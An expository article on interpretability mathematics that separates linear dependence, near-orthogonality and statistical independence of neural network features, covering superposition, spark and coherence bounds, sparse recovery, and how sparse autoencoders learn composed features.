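# Linear dependence, near-orthogonality and statistical independence of neural network features

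## What each of the three properties describes

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors (ordered lists of numbers), one for each layer. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, commonly describe each vector in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve that bends to the left. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's space, and the layer's vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. On many accounts, a layer holds more features than its vector has entries.

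That description involves three mathematical properties: whether the feature directions are linearly dependent, how close they are to being at right angles, and whether the features occur independently of one another in the data. Writers use "independent" and "orthogonal" for more than one of these properties, so it is easy to establish one and think you have established another.

### The model h = Wf

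Let d be the number of dimensions of a layer (in the simplest case, its number of neurons) and n the number of features. The activation h is the layer's vector of d numbers on one input. Feature i has a feature value f_i, which gives how strongly the feature is present on that input and is zero when the feature is absent. It also has a feature direction w_i, a vector of d numbers that stays the same from input to input. The activation is the weighted sum

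h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_n w_n,

or h = Wf for short, where the matrix W has the directions as its columns and f lists the values. The letter k stands for the number of values that are nonzero on one input. Features are sparse when k is small compared with n.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, the direction for French text is (1, 0), and the direction for dogs is (0.6, 0.8). A text with value 1 for French and 2 for dogs gives h = (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

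Only the step from values to activation is linear, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out. Working out whether raw text mentions a dog may take any amount of nonlinear computation. The model is also an approximation for real networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) writes it with an added constant vector and an "approximately equal" sign. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* collects cases that fit the model badly. In one, an image classifier's label for a picture changes from cougar to fire screen when researchers only rescale the activation of a middle layer. If directions carried all the meaning, rescaling would change how strongly the network represents the cougar, but the label would stay the same.

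The inner product of two vectors, written w₁ · w₂, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself. Dividing the inner product of two vectors by both lengths gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at a right angle) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The French and dog directions both have length 1 and their inner product is 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. The simplest way to read the French value off the activation is to take the inner product of h with (1, 0). Because the two directions overlap, this gives 2.2 instead of the true value of 1. The extra 1.2 comes from the dog feature, and researchers call it interference.

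In superposition, a layer represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions and rebuild them with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at a right angle and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them along overlapping directions, despite the interference this caused.

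Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explicitly include recovery in the definition of superposition. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover every value to within a stated tolerance. Overlap alone is too easy to achieve, since anyone can write down a million directions in a plane. Polysemanticity, in which single neurons respond to several features, is not enough either. Shi and colleagues start with two features on two neurons, one each, and rotate them by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the features' directions are still at a right angle and rotating back undoes the mixing. Bricken and colleagues reach the same result with a single on-off neuron that must help predict the next word when exactly one of four features, A to D, is present. If the neuron fires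 for A alone, the prediction loss is about 0.8; if it fires for A and B, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

Researchers do not know the directions in a trained network in advance, so they often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active units, called latents, out of many. Each latent has a direction, which researchers treat as an estimate of one of the w_i. Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents to a layer of 512 neurons, and focused mostly on a run with 4,096.

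### The set, the pair and the data

A set of directions is linearly dependent if at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others. Equivalently, some weights c₁, …, c_n, not all zero, make c₁w₁ + … + c_n w_n equal to the zero vector. Dependence is a property of the whole set. Three directions in a plane, no two of them on the same line, are dependent even though every pair is independent, so checking pairs cannot reveal the dependence. Linear dependence also has no degrees: (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are as linearly independent as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent directions, so any set of n > d directions is dependent, whatever the network. The 4,096 directions that Bricken and colleagues studied in a 512-dimensional space are therefore dependent, whatever they mean, and different lists of feature values can produce the same activation.

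Near-orthogonality is about pairs, and it does come in degrees. The usual measure is the coherence of the set, written μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions:

μ = max over i ≠ j of |w_i · w_j| / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_j‖),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Coherence is 0 when all the directions are orthogonal and 1 when two of them lie on one line, whether they point the same way or in opposite ways. No agreed value marks where "nearly orthogonal" begins, so a claim of that kind says little without a number. And coherence reports only the worst pair. One pair of near-duplicates among ten thousand directions pushes μ close to 1, however small the other cosines are.

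Statistical independence concerns the feature values f_i, not the directions. Two feature values are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. For features that are either on or off, this means that the share of inputs with both equals the product of the two shares. If a tenth of all texts are in French and a twentieth mention a dog, the two features are independent only if one text in two hundred is in French and mentions a dog. In a collection that mixes English financial news with French pet forums, the same two features are strongly dependent, although the network and W are unchanged.

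Uncorrelatedness is a weaker condition than independence. Two values are uncorrelated when the average of their product equals the product of their averages, which rules out only a linear relation between them. Suppose f₁ is 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and f₂ is 1 when f₁ is 1 and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 1 and 1/3, and the average of their product is 1/3, so they are uncorrelated even though f₁ determines f₂. Independent values with finite variance are always uncorrelated. The converse is true for a pair of on-off features but not in general.

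Rare co-occurrence differs from statistical independence. Two independent features that are each present on 1 percent of inputs appear together on one input in ten thousand. Two features that are each present on one input in ten thousand, and always on the same one, appear together just as often, but they are as dependent as two features can be. Mutually exclusive features never appear together, and they are also dependent, because the presence of one rules out the other. Features A to D in the one-neuron example are mutually exclusive. A correlation coefficient can make this dependence look negligible. For two mutually exclusive features that are each present on 1 percent of inputs, it is about −0.01.

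*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains superposition by two factors: high-dimensional spaces contain very many nearly orthogonal directions, and few features are active at once. The first factor is about geometry and the second is about data, but the second is sparsity rather than statistical independence.

### Four cases that pull the properties apart

The directions (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44) are linearly independent, so every point in the plane is a weighted sum of the two in exactly one way. Both feature values can therefore be recovered from the activation h. Dividing the second entry of h by 0.44 gives f₂, and subtracting 0.9 f₂ from the first entry gives f₁. But the directions are far from orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 and an angle of only 26 degrees. As a result, the inner product of h with (1, 0) is f₁ + 0.9 f₂ instead of f₁ alone.

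Random directions in a high-dimensional space can be nearly orthogonal but linearly dependent. For example, we can generate 5,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions by choosing each entry as +1 or −1 with a coin flip. Two such directions agree on about half of their entries, so the positive and negative terms of their inner product nearly cancel, and their cosine is typically about 0.03 in size. *More advanced material*, part of an online textbook on data science, gives the corresponding theorem for two directions picked uniformly at random: the larger the dimension, the more likely they are to be nearly orthogonal. But at most 1,000 of the 5,000 directions can be linearly independent, and the rest are weighted sums of those.

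Features with exactly orthogonal directions can have completely dependent values. Suppose one feature has direction (1, 0), another has direction (0, 1), and both always have the same value, as might happen with two words that occur only as a fixed phrase. The directions are linearly independent and their coherence is zero, but every activation lies on the diagonal through (1, 1), so it is impossible to tell from the activations that there are two features rather than one.

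Shi and colleagues describe a one-dimensional layer that holds two features, with directions 1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is present with probability p regardless of the other, so their values are statistically independent. Their directions, however, are linearly dependent and have the highest possible coherence, because they lie on the same line. Since h is zero both when the two features are present and when neither is, how well a decoder can recover them depends on how rarely they are present together.

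The only strict implication between any of the three properties is that nonzero vectors that are exactly orthogonal to one another are linearly independent. If c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ = 0, taking the inner product of both sides with w₁ leaves only c₁ times the squared length of w₁, which must equal zero. Since w₁ has nonzero length, c₁ must be zero, and the same argument applies to every other coefficient. *Orthogonal vectors and vector spaces*, an online text on linear algebra, states the implication for pairs of vectors and states that its converse is false. For example, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44) are linearly independent but not orthogonal.

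The proof does not work for nearly orthogonal vectors. Each of the other n − 1 terms leaves a small remainder, and enough of these can cancel the term with c₁. Low coherence guarantees linear independence only when μ is below 1/(n − 1). For this guarantee to hold with 5,000 directions, μ must be below about 0.0002, far less than the 0.03 of a typical random pair in 1,000 dimensions.

Properties of the feature directions don't imply properties of the feature values, or the reverse, because the model allows any W to be combined with any distribution of f. In a trained network the two may well be connected, since training fits the directions to data, but only experiments can show whether they are.

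### Why the words get mixed

The shared vocabulary is older than deep learning and comes from geometry. Statisticians can write N measurements of a variable as a vector with N entries. *Lecture 17*, a mathematics worksheet from Harvard, does this with four data points, which give the vectors X = (−1, 2, 4, −5) and Y = (−1, 5, 0, −4). The entries of each vector average zero, so the correlation of the variables is the inner product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, here 31 / (√46 × √42), or about 0.71. This is also the cosine similarity of the vectors. If two variables with zero mean are uncorrelated, their vectors are at a right angle, so statisticians who call the variables orthogonal are using the word in its geometric sense.

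The economist Ragnar Frisch was working this way in the 1920s. The headings of his *Correlation and Scatter in Statistical Variables* (1929) cover vectors and matrices, "uncorrelated variables and orthogonal transformations", and "collinear sets and perfect correlation". Two years later, in *Statistical Correlation and the Theory of Cluster Types*, Frisch and Mudgett asked which variables in a population "can be considered independent" but, for simplicity, considered only linear relationships. By that standard, a variable can count as independent of another that completely determines it, if the relationship is nonlinear.

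A feature in a neural network has two vectors associated with it. Its direction w_i has d entries, one for each dimension of the layer, and the vector of its values has N entries, one for each input. "Orthogonal features" can mean that the features' directions are orthogonal or that their value vectors are.

Even when applied to records of values, the terms have different meanings. Over four inputs, two mutually exclusive features might have the records (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). These are orthogonal and linearly independent, but their correlation is −1/3. Features with the records (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) are statistically independent over those inputs, since each is present on half of them and both on a quarter, but the cosine between the records is 0.5. Orthogonal and uncorrelated mean the same thing only if at least one of the variables averages zero. A feature whose value is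 never negative averages zero only if it is always absent. Rodgers, Nicewander and Toothaker explained these distinctions to statisticians in a 1984 article, *Linearly Independent, Orthogonal, and Uncorrelated Variables*. The blog post *Orthogonality in Statistics* still conflates the terms, stating that in statistics orthogonality "means uncorrelated, or linearly independent".

Interpretability research inherited these words and their ambiguity. Bricken and colleagues introduce superposition as a network's representing "more independent 'features' of the data than it has neurons", and in the next sentence call the feature directions an "overcomplete linear basis". If "independent" meant linearly independent, the two phrases would contradict each other, because an overcomplete set has more members than dimensions. (A basis is linearly independent by definition, so "dictionary" is a safer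 term than "overcomplete basis".) If it meant statistically independent, the phrase would be a claim about the training text and would exclude the mutually exclusive features in the same paper. It most likely just means "distinct". Elsewhere Bricken and colleagues hope for "independent components, each of which we can understand on its own", where "independent" describes how the components can be explained rather than their vectors or probabilities.

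Elhage and colleagues also write of "independent features of the input", and the features in their basic experiments are statistically independent. They generated the data by drawing each feature value separately, as zero with a fixed probability and otherwise as a random number between 0 and 1. When one of their trained models represents more features than it has dimensions, the features have independent values but linearly dependent directions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* is otherwise careful about terms, but at one point it describes ordinary feature representations as made of "linearly independent features". It illustrates superposition with a layer of width 10,000 that represents a million features, at most 10,000 of which could have linearly independent directions.

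## Three feature directions in a plane: what linear dependence rules out

A linear readout can recover the values of two features exactly even when their directions in a plane lie close together. If a third feature direction lies in the same plane, no linear readout can be exact for all three features on every input, however widely the directions are spaced.

### Two directions 30 degrees apart

Let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.866, 0.5), two unit vectors 30 degrees apart. With feature values of 3 and 1, the activation is h = (3.866, 0.5). Its inner product with w₁ is 3.866, which includes 0.866 of interference from the second feature.

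A linear readout estimates the value of feature i as the inner product of h with a fixed probe vector b_i, and a different choice of probe avoids the interference. The probe for the first feature should have an inner product of 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₂, as b₁ = (1, −1.732) does. Its inner product with h is 3.866 − 0.866 = 3. Similarly, b₂ = (0, 2) gives 1 for the second feature. These probes recover every pair of values exactly, however often the features occur and whether or not they occur together.

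The small angle makes the readings more sensitive to errors in the activation, which can come from rounding or from content that the model h = Wf leaves out. A probe at a right angle to w₂ picks up only the part of w₁ that is also at a right angle to w₂. That part has length sin 30° = 0.5, so the probe needs a length of 1/0.5 = 2. Both probes have this length, so a small error in the activation can be twice as large in a reading. At an angle of 1 degree, it can be about 57 times as large. Without noise, the readings are exact at any angle, as long as the directions do not lie on one line.

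Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, draw the same situation with two features of a text, "cat" and "happy". The two directions are not orthogonal, but both readings are perfect because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's direction. Exact reading requires each probe to be orthogonal to the other features' directions, but the feature directions themselves can overlap.

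This distinction matters for interpreting sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to compute the latents from the activation and another to rebuild the activation from the latents. The two sets often differ, and there has been some confusion about which contains the "true" feature vectors. Garg and colleagues say that a feature has both a direction and a probe, which can be different vectors. In the example above, b₁ and w₁ are 60 degrees apart. But they prove that if all directions and probes have length 1 and the reading errors shrink to zero, each probe must line up with its own feature's direction, and different features must have orthogonal directions.

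### A third direction

Now place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). Each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5, so the coherence is 0.5, compared with 0.87 for the pair at 30 degrees. By that measure the three directions are closer to orthogonal. But they add up to zero:

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = (0, 0).

If all three features have the value 1, the activation is therefore the same as when all three are absent. Shi and colleagues use this example and note that no decoder of any kind can separate the two cases. The rest of the network cannot separate them either if this layer is its only source of information about the input.

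More generally, adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation unchanged. For example, the values (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) both give h = (1.5, 0.866). If values can be negative, collisions occur with fewer active features. Because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, the first two features at value 1 give the same activation as the third at value −1.

In many models, however, feature values are never negative, which makes them much easier to recover. Suppose only the first feature is active, with value t. The inner products of h with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU turns these into (t, 0, 0), which is correct for every t ≥ 0. Elhage and colleagues found this triangular arrangement in some of their trained toy models.

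The ReLU readout is no longer exact when two features are active. For the values (2, 1, 0), the inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the ReLU returns (1.5, 0, 0), which misses the second feature. The correct values can still be recovered from the activation. Subtracting the smallest inner product from all three gives (3, 1.5, 0), and multiplying by 2/3 gives (2, 1, 0). This works whenever the values are nonnegative and at least one feature is absent, because the smallest value is then zero. Two different lists of values with the same activation differ by a constant added to all three entries, so only one of them can have zero as its smallest entry.

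### More directions than dimensions

The list (1, 1, 1) belongs to the null space of W, the set of all lists c with Wc = 0. Adding any such c to the feature values f does not change the activation, since W(f + c) = Wf. With n directions in d dimensions, the null space has at least n − d dimensions. For the 4,096 directions that Bricken and colleagues studied in a layer of 512 neurons, it has at least 3,584 dimensions.

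The activation alone therefore does not determine the feature values. In the triangle, the activation (1, 0) fits the values (1, 0, 0), (0, −1, −1) and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), among others. Of all the lists that fit, (1, 0, 0) has the fewest nonzero values, and (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) has the smallest sum of squares. A statement such as "the first feature has value 1" is true only under a further assumption about which lists can occur.

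A probe can sometimes read an individual feature exactly even when the full set of directions is linearly dependent. For example, if a fourth direction is perpendicular to the plane of the triangle, the four directions lie in three dimensions and are dependent, but a probe can still read the fourth feature exactly. This is possible for a feature if and only if its direction is not a weighted sum of the others. When n exceeds d and no direction is the zero vector, at most d − 1 features can meet this condition.

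*Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013) considers signals built from a dictionary with dependent members and points out that all the competing lists build the same signal. Someone who wants only the signal can therefore ignore the ambiguity. Similarly, if later layers receive only a layer's activation h, they respond identically to every list that produces h, so the ambiguity affects an explanation of which features are present but not the network's output.

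No choice of n linear probes can read all n features exactly on every input when n is greater than d. If the probes are the columns of a matrix B, the entry in row i and column j of BᵀW is b_i · w_j, the response of probe i to feature j. Reading every feature exactly on every input requires BᵀW = I, the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity has rank n, meaning that all n of its columns are linearly independent. But W maps n values to d numbers and Bᵀ maps those d numbers back to n, so the rank of BᵀW is at most d.

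The sum of the squared entries of the error matrix BᵀW − I is at least n − d. For any unit vector c in the null space of W, BᵀWc = 0, so the error matrix turns c into −c, which also has length 1. The null space contains at least n − d mutually orthogonal unit vectors, and each contributes 1 to the sum. With the triangle's own directions as probes, the diagonal of BᵀW is correct and the six other entries are −0.5, for a total squared error of 1.5. Shortening the probes to two thirds of their length reduces the total to 1, which is exactly n − d.

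Shi and colleagues derive a bound on average error from this. If the feature values are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared error of a linear readout, summed over all features, is at least σ²(n − d). With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, that is at least 87.5 percent of the total variance. The bound does not apply to nonlinear decoders, and it also depends on the statistics of the values. Suppose the three values in the triangle are a text's shares of three topics, which always sum to 1. Then f_i equals (2/3)(w_i · h) + 1/3 exactly. This dependence between the values makes exact recovery possible even though the directions are still linearly dependent.

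Several arguments in interpretability rely only on these facts about dimension, including the case for overcomplete dictionaries. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. Independent component analysis (ICA), in its standard form, looks for an invertible matrix that converts the activations into signals that are as statistically independent as possible. An invertible matrix is square, so ICA also returns at most d directions, even if the data contain many more features with independent values. On activations from the triangle, both methods return at most two directions. A researcher who expects more than d features needs a method that can return more than d directions. However, linear algebra does not show that those features exist, and a dictionary of 4,096 members is not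 evidence that they do, because anyone can choose that size in advance.

Dependence also limits how selectively a researcher can edit an activation. In the triangle, the inner products of h with the three directions add up to zero for every h, so raising one of them by 1 lowers the other two by 1 in total. Using other probes leaves a similar limit, because any n probes in d dimensions are linearly dependent when n exceeds d. Some weighted sum of their readings is therefore zero on every activation, and a reading with a nonzero weight in that sum cannot change unless at least one other reading changes too. The changes in the other readings may be very small, and a threshold may hide them.

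### When sparsity makes the values unique

If few features are active at once, most of the lists of feature values that fit an activation are ruled out because they have too many nonzero values. Whether only one remains depends on the spark, the smallest number of directions in the set that are linearly dependent. Donoho and Elad (2003) introduced the spark in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, which studies the sparsest way to build a signal from a dictionary. The name combines "sparse" and "rank", according to *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012).

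Rank is the largest number of linearly independent directions in a set, and spark is the smallest number of linearly dependent ones. The two can differ greatly. A set of 1,000 orthogonal directions plus a copy of one of them has rank 1,000 and spark 2. The spark of a set of nonzero directions is at least 2, and it equals 2 when two of them lie on one line. If there are n directions in d dimensions and n exceeds d, the spark is at most d + 1, because any d + 1 directions in d dimensions are dependent. The triangle has spark 3.

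The main theorem is that an activation always determines which list with at most k nonzero values produced it exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves both implications. To show that a spark greater than 2k is sufficient, suppose two different lists f and g, each with at most k nonzero values, give the same activation. Then W(f − g) = 0, and f − g has at most 2k nonzero values. The directions corresponding to those values are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 2k.

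Conversely, suppose the spark is 2k or less. Then some nonzero list c with at most 2k nonzero values satisfies Wc = 0. Split its nonzero values into two groups of at most k, let f contain the first group, and let g contain the second group with the signs reversed. Then f − g = c, so f and g are different lists with the same activation.

In the triangle, this construction splits (1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1), the collision found above. Since the spark is 3, the theorem guarantees uniqueness for one active feature but not for two. When values cannot be negative, (0, 0, −1) is not allowed, so the triangle can hold two active features. For nonnegative values, a spark above 2k is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary.

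The theorem does not depend on the angles between directions. Three directions at 0, 1 and 2 degrees have spark 3, and so do three directions spaced 120 degrees apart. In d dimensions, directions are in general position if every d of them are linearly independent. The spark is then d + 1, its maximum. In that case, as *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) notes, any list with up to d/2 nonzero values is the unique sparsest one for its activation. Random directions are normally in general position. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) states that the spark is d + 1 with probability 1 if the entries of W are drawn independently from a bell curve.

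When more than d/2 features are active, some different lists of feature values produce the same activation, but such lists may be rare. *Spark Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization* (2016) argues that with spark d + 1, almost all lists with fewer than d nonzero values are recoverable in principle. For example, with five directions in general position in three dimensions and two features active, each pair of features produces activations in its own plane, and two different planes through the origin meet only along a line. An activation is ambiguous only if it falls on one of those lines. This almost never happens when the feature values come from a continuous distribution, but features that are always exactly 0 or 1 could produce ambiguous activations systematically.

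Uniqueness guarantees recovery of the feature values only when the activation is measured exactly. Consider eleven directions in four dimensions of the form (1, t, t², t³), with t = 1.00, 1.01 and so on up to 1.10. Any four are linearly independent, essentially because a cubic equation has at most three solutions. The spark is therefore 5, so the activation determines the feature values whenever at most two features are active, even though every pair of directions has a cosine similarity above 0.99. But giving the second feature value 3 and the fourth value 1 produces almost the same activation as giving the first value 1 and the third value 3. The two activations agree in the first three entries and differ by 0.000006 in the last, so even slight noise makes them indistinguishable in practice.

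Tolerating noise requires small sets of directions to be far from linearly dependent. The restricted isometry property requires that, for some number δ below 1 and every list f with at most k nonzero values, the squared length of Wf lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of f. Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices*, describe it as "a numerically robust notion of spark". Any k of the directions must be close to orthogonal and close to length 1, so the angles between them matter again when there is noise.

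### From coherence to spark

Calculating the spark of a large set is usually impractical, since it requires a search through subsets of directions. Coherence is much easier, because it requires only the pairs, and it gives a lower bound:

spark ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

Bruckstein and colleagues prove this with a theorem about eigenvalues, but it also follows from the earlier result that p directions are linearly independent whenever μ is below 1/(p − 1). A dependent set therefore has at least 1 + 1/μ members. By the uniqueness theorem, an activation then determines any k active features if k is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2.

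Low coherence is thus sufficient for uniqueness, but the coherence bound often greatly understates how many active features are allowed. Suppose 5,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions have random entries drawn from a bell curve. The least orthogonal of the 12.5 million pairs has a cosine of about 0.17. The coherence bound guarantees uniqueness for up to 3 active features, whereas the spark of 1,001 guarantees it for up to 500. Spacing the directions better would close little of this gap. Fickus and colleagues show that when n is at least 2d, 1/μ cannot exceed √(2d). In 1,000 dimensions that is about 45, so the coherence bound cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 22 active features.

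The bound is exact for some sets. The triangle has μ = 1/2 and spark 3, and Fickus and colleagues identify larger families that combine the lowest possible coherence with the lowest spark that this coherence allows. They call these sets the "worst of the best". It is possible to write down a small one by hand. There are ten ways to divide six objects into two groups of three. Give each division a direction with six entries, +1 for the objects in one group and −1 for those in the other. The entries of each direction add up to zero, so all ten lie in a five-dimensional space. Every pair has a cosine of 1/3 or −1/3, and no ten directions in five dimensions can have a lower coherence. Yet these four add up to zero:

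(1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1)
(1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1)
(−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1)
(−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1)

The spark is therefore 4, so if values can be negative, uniqueness holds for only one active feature. Ten random directions in the same space have a higher coherence but a spark of 6, so uniqueness holds for up to two active features. The example also contradicts a remark by Bruckstein and colleagues that sets with the lowest possible coherence have the highest possible spark.

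In higher dimensions, an orderly dictionary can also have low coherence but contain a small linearly dependent set. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) describes a dictionary that combines the d coordinate axes, each a single spike, with the d waves of the discrete Fourier transform. With d = 1,024, it has 2,048 directions and a coherence of 1/32, or about 0.03. But the sum of 32 evenly spaced spikes equals a weighted sum of 32 waves, so those 64 directions are linearly dependent. A random set of the same size would have about five times the coherence, but its spark would be 1,025, meaning that any 1,024 of its directions would be linearly independent.

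## A thousand animals built from fifty attributes: when some features are sums of others

In an online discussion in 2025, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq described a case in which two different lists of feature values fit the same activation and both are correct.

Suppose a language model has a thousand features for animals, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot, and that few of them are active at once. Their directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the layer's space. Fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, have directions that span the same subspace. Each animal direction is therefore a weighted sum of attribute directions, with weights that describe the animal. Some of the model's circuits (parts of the network that each carry out one computation) use the animal features as input, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute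 features, for example to infer that a furry animal may trigger allergies. The size attribute also applies to houses and economies, so the model uses it even when no animal is present.

### Four animals and two attributes

An example with two attributes can be worked by hand. Size has direction (1, 0) and furriness has direction (0, 1). Small animals have negative size, and hairless animals have negative furriness. The animals are bear (1, 1), elephant (1, −1), rabbit (−1, 1) and frog (−1, −1). A text about an elephant gives h = (1, −1).

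The inner products of h with (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a size of 1 and a furriness of −1. Each animal's probe is half its direction. The readings are 0 for the bear, 1 for the elephant, −1 for the rabbit and 0 for the frog. A ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which makes all six values correct.

But they can't all be coefficients in h = Wf, because that would count the activation twice. The elephant contributes 1 × (1, −1), which is the whole activation. The attributes contribute 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1), which is also (1, −1), so the total is (2, −2). In the full version, the thousand animal terms add up to h and so do the fifty attribute terms, so all 1,050 together give 2h.

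Halving every value corrects the sum, but the dictionary then gives the elephant a value of 0.5, while the circuit that looks up facts about elephants reads a value of 1. Halving the lengths of the directions instead keeps the values correct and works for the elephant, but it fails for a large house with h = (1, 0). The house gives readings of 0.5 for bear and elephant, which a suitable threshold removes, leaving a size of 1 as its only nonzero value. The size direction therefore needs its full length to rebuild (1, 0), and the furriness direction needs its full length for a furry rug. The elephant's attributes then already add up to its activation, so the elephant direction would have to be zero.

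In fifty dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14, so probes can read the animals approximately as long as few are active. Probes can read the attributes exactly because their directions are linearly independent. Bushnaq points out that interpretability researchers often make three assumptions: that each feature is a single number, that a probe can approximately read it, and that the activation is the sum of all the features' contributions. The third does not follow from the other two.

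### Why more dimensions would not help

The elephant direction is a weighted sum of its fifty attribute directions, so these 51 directions are linearly dependent even in a layer with 1,000 dimensions, where 51 random directions would almost certainly be independent. Any 1,050 directions in fifty dimensions must be dependent, but the problem here comes from the sum, not the number of directions. The weights in that sum are meaningful because they describe an elephant. The feature values are also linked, because whenever the elephant feature has value 1, its attributes have the values that elephants have.

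Choosing the sparsest list does not determine each feature's value either. For a text about an elephant, the sparsest list contains only the elephant feature. It gives size a value of 0, although a circuit that reads size from the same activation gets 1.

Any choice of dictionary therefore complicates the explanation of some circuits. If the dictionary contains only animals, a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections, one to each animal. If it contains only attributes, every circuit that stores a fact about one animal has fifty connections. If it contains both, each at half value, both kinds of circuit look complicated. In the small version, the elephant probe's reading of 1 is the sum of 0.5 from the elephant, 0.25 from size and 0.25 from furriness.

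### Are the attributes the real units?

One commenter replied that the attributes are the real features and that an animal is only a set of attributes that often occur together. On this view, a true elephant feature would need its own direction, like a label, so that the model could distinguish a tiny, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes.

Bushnaq conceded that the model cannot combine an elephant with arbitrary attribute values, but it can add a few attributes to one. In fifty dimensions, adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction lowers the elephant reading from 1 to about 0.86, which leaves the elephant easy to recognise. He also argued that calling the attributes basic does not make the network easier to understand. Researchers can also describe any network in terms of its neurons, but they gave up on that because the computations looked too tangled.

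Another commenter imagined training the model further on which animals' names score well in Scrabble. New circuits would detect "grey, big, mammal and high-scoring", while the old ones would still detect "grey, big and mammal", so the old and new circuits would not use the same elephant feature. Bushnaq answered that further training can also shift an ordinary elephant direction slightly, and that a good tool should identify two closely related features in either case.

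He added that the argument would still hold if each animal also had a random label in fifty extra dimensions. This version is weaker, because a dictionary of fifty attributes and a thousand labels, without the rest of each animal direction, can give every feature its correct value and still add up to h. The complexity remains, since a circuit that reads the full elephant direction is connected to the label and to all the attributes.

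Others asked whether this double counting was just the usual interference between overlapping directions, which sparse recovery can handle. The double counting is exactly a factor of two in a space of any size, whereas interference from random directions shrinks as the space gets larger. Sparse recovery is also guaranteed to work only when few values are nonzero, and an elephant has a value for all fifty attributes.

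The thought experiment proves that features can be readable without forming a dictionary, but it is not evidence that trained models contain such features. Bushnaq guesses that they are common, because there is no obvious reason for a model's many circuits to share one dictionary.

### Red triangles

The commenter who favoured attributes compared the animals to the "red triangle" problem, in which a sparse autoencoder learns one latent for red triangles instead of one for red and one for triangles. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) explains why training can reward this. Training often includes an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents' activations. If red and triangle have orthogonal directions of length 1 and both have value 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them has an activation of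 only 1.41.

Learning the combination can also leave no latent for a rare feature. With three latents and three features (red, triangle and a rare one), the autoencoder may use its latents for red alone, triangle alone and the two together, and miss the rare feature. Extra latents may not help, because training can use them for mixtures of red and triangle in other proportions.

Till uses this to reinterpret a result from Bricken and colleagues. Their autoencoder with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their autoencoder with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the model's true features were finer still. Till suggests that the model may have only a few features, for the word, the genre and the topic, and that wider autoencoders have room for more combinations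 of them.

Red and triangle vary separately in the data, since there are red squares and blue triangles, whereas an elephant never appears without its attributes, such as its size.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the argument with four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. Every input contained one x and one y, and the four possible pairs were equally common. A toy model like those Elhage and colleagues used stored the features in two dimensions, with x₁ opposite x₂ on one axis and y₁ opposite y₂ on the other. Large and small, furry and hairless are arranged the same way in the example above, and the pairs lie on the diagonals, like the animals.

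They then trained sparse autoencoders on the toy model's activations. When the two features in a pair always had equal values, all five autoencoders at one setting learned pairs, and only one learned any of the original features. When the values varied separately, nearly all the autoencoders learned pairs, across a range of learning rates and penalty strengths. Some autoencoders still learned pairs even when 75 percent of inputs contained just one feature.

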